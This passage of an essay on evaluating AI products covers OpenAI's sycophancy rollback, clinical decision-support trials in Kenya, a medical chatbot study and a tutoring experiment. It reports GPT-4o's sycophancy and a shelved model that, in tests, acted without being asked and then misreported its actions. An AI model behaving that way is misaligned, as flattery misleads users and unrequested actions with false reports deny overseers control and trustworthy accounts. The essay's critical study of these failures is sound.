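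In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is fair, but the testers' warning was vague. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. A company that canceled every launch when somebody felt uneasy would release very little, but it could delay the launch for a few days while someone reads the conversations that caused the unease and writes a test for whatever they find.

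### Will OpenAI let qualitative concerns block a launch?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to do this based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and might let volunteers try some models early.

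In September 2026, OpenAI canceled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that, in tests, the model could do things users hadn't asked for and then misreport what it had done. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

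The cancellation supports part of the promise. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and not to block a launch directly. But this time, the model's misleading reports helped stop a commercially valuable release. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model was expected to be a major improvement over its predecessor, especially at working without human help.

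But the most important difference from the GPT-4o case is that tests found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-4o had done well in its tests, and the only warning was that some testers felt uneasy. The reports on Astra don't mention an A/B test in which users liked the model. Acting without permission is also much easier to recognize as a fault than excessive warmth, which many users enjoy. The cancellation therefore shows that OpenAI will block a launch when its tests find bad behavior. We still don't know whether it would block a popular model because a few testers felt uneasy about it.

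### Did AI Consult help patients?

At Penda's clinics, reviewers' scores can be compared with patients' outcomes. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, provide most of the care. As they fill in a patient's electronic record, AI Consult checks each stage in the background, but they still make every decision. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no concern, a yellow bell for advice the clinician may open, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

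From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each record from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows results for the main period, which began on March 1. The error rates are approximate because they are worked out from the reductions the paper reports.

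| Aspect of care | Error rate without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are substantial improvements for a tool that only gives advice, but the physicians judged only the written records. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote notes with a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from clinicians writing down more of what they were already doing. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, though random disagreement would make the improvement look smaller.

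The tool looked better in model graders' ratings than in the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already checked these records during the visit and the clinicians had revised them to address its feedback, so a second language model might rate them too highly. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyze it and selected the physicians, so it is reassuring that the main result uses the less favorable physician ratings.

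### What Penda changed during the rollout

The version of the tool that reduced errors was a revision of the one Penda first released. Clinicians reported being asked for details the clinics don't normally record and for tests they don't offer, so Penda revised the prompt and the thresholds for alerts. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool's advice came too late to be useful when many clinicians used it at once, a fault that testing had missed. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time under three seconds.

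Even then, many clinicians ignored red alerts that Penda's reviewers considered sound. Penda started tracking the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, told clinicians how they compared with their peers, and offered coaching. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it would have stayed at 40% among those without it.

The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. The researchers see this as evidence that the active support worked. That is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance, and Penda had changed the software, the prompt and the coaching at around the same time. The reduction in test-ordering errors was, if anything, slightly smaller in the later period.

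### What happened to the patients

When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. Detecting a difference that small would take about 24,400 patients in each group, roughly three times as many as responded.

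These figures also show that outcomes can be only loosely related to ratings. The physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits, yet around 96% of patients who answered said they felt better. Many common illnesses clear up whether or not the treatment was right, so a patient's recovery is weak evidence of the quality of one visit.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later measured patient outcomes directly in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

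| Measure | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Patients' satisfaction, median score | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and for the treatment plan 71% higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centers involved, put this finding in the headline of its news item, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), and reported the main result, that the tool didn't significantly reduce treatment failures, in the text.

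The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because some clinics' patients were unevenly split between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted result runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

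Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is right in absolute terms, since their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. But failures were rare to begin with, and the interval around that estimate is consistent with the tool preventing nearly half of them. The trial found a clear improvement in reviewers' scores without a detectable improvement in health, but this doesn't show that better records make no difference to patients.

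One possible reason is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Also, Penda was already a well-run network with regular audits, so there may have been less to improve than in an ordinary clinic.

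### Can people use a chatbot's medical knowledge?

AI Consult advises trained clinicians, who can recognize a sensible suggestion. Members of the public may find that harder. In the University of Oxford-led study *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

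| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better on either task than people who used their own sources. Both the users and the model made mistakes in these conversations. Some users left out important symptoms, and some didn't choose the right condition when the model suggested it among others. The Los Angeles caseworkers similarly overlooked correct suggestions about SNAP.

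Bean and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated patients didn't predict how real people would fare. Testing with simulated users may therefore mislead teams, because a model playing a patient tends to describe symptoms more completely than a worried person does.

The participants were imagining symptoms they had read about, and people in real pain might describe theirs better or worse. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is too large to dismiss. A reviewer who graded the models' answers to the full scenarios would have learned almost nothing about how well the public would do with them.

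### Help with practice and later learning

A response can also help with the task at hand while defeating the user's larger purpose. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During math practice, some students had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, others had a tutor version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a control group had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

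| | Practice grades, compared with control | Exam grades, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot apparently relied on it too much. They didn't realize it had set them back, so the team wouldn't have learned of the problem from their ratings. Students with the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam, although they hadn't. Reviewers might have missed the problem too, because a complete worked solution looks like an excellent answer to a math question.

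Students using the tutor version avoided the harm and did much better in practice, but they showed no measurable gain in learning. A company that reported only the practice grades could have claimed that its product more than doubled students' performance.

Once a team knows from this result that full solutions can harm learning, it can add a review criterion that a reply must leave the next step to the student. It can then test later versions against that criterion without running another exam.

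### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores | Whether responses meet stated criteria | Whether users understand them, follow them or benefit |
| Users' signals | Where people are dissatisfied, confused or leaving | Whether the responses were right |
| A/B test of approval | Whether a change made people like or use the product more | Whether they are better off |
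| Test of people using the product | Whether users reach the right decision with it | Whether they would do so in real life, and what would follow |
| Outcome trial | Whether having the product changed users' health, learning or income | Which part was responsible, and whether the next version will do the same |

J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* similarly states that data on engagement and technical performance can't show by themselves whether a product improves people's lives. J-PAL is a research network that runs and promotes randomized trials, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the Penda and Turkish results support the point.

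An A/B test and an outcome trial can use the same method but differ in what the team measures. The Indiana SNAP chatbot's team, for example, could give a new version to half of its users. Thumbs-up ratings would show which version people like, and the number of eligible users who go on to apply would show which version helps more people get benefits.

### Are outcome trials too slow?

The AI Consult trial seems to support the objection that outcome trials take too long for a product that changes every month. It tested a tool running on GPT-4o, and much stronger models were available by the time the results appeared in June 2026, more than a year after enrollment began. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a snapshot, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

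Most of that delay came after the trial ended, though. Enrollment and follow-up took about 14 weeks. The researchers submitted the paper in December 2025, and the journal accepted it in June 2026. A team running a trial for its own use doesn't have to wait for a journal.

Some outcomes are also quick to measure. Suppose 40% of the SNAP chatbot's users apply for benefits within a month, and the team wants to detect a rise to 45%. It needs about 1,530 users in each group, by the formula for separate samples. If the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week, the team could enroll them within days and have an answer about a month later, as long as the state can tell the team how many people in each group applied.

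The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) recommends quick evaluations of immediate effects during pilots and a fuller study of medium- and long-term outcomes after the full release, repeated if the product or its setting changes substantially. It also suggests ways to randomize without permanently denying anyone the product. A team can randomly vary when people get access, which fits easily into a gradual release, or give everyone access and randomly choose who receives encouragement or training.

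A trial's findings can also remain useful after the model is replaced. Whether clinicians act on red alerts depends on the pop-up, the coaching and the pace of the clinic as well as on the model, so clinicians could still ignore the alerts if Penda replaced GPT-4o with a better model. When a product keeps changing during a trial, the result is an average across versions. A health ministry needs that average to decide whether to pay for the service, although it can't be used to judge a single edit to the prompt.

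The team can then use the trial to find out which of its everyday measures are worth tracking. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert on treatment, 54% of those that ended with a yellow one and 34% of those that ended with a green one, so the treatment alert is a reasonable quick guide to how physicians would judge the treatment. The colors of the alerts on tests ordered had no clear relationship to errors. Nobody has yet shown that either the alerts or the physicians' ratings predict which patients recover, so a team that improves those scores every month is only assuming that more patients will recover as a result.

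The objection is strongest when the important outcomes are rare. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events such as hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients, and those involved decided not to extend the trial. Few product teams could run a study that large, so for rare and serious harms they have to rely on expert review and on investigating individual cases. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the first study, and reviewers judged that in six, AI Consult's alerts might have prevented harm if clinicians had seen and followed them. In one case, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant with low oxygen, but clinicians couldn't reliably see its red alerts at the time.
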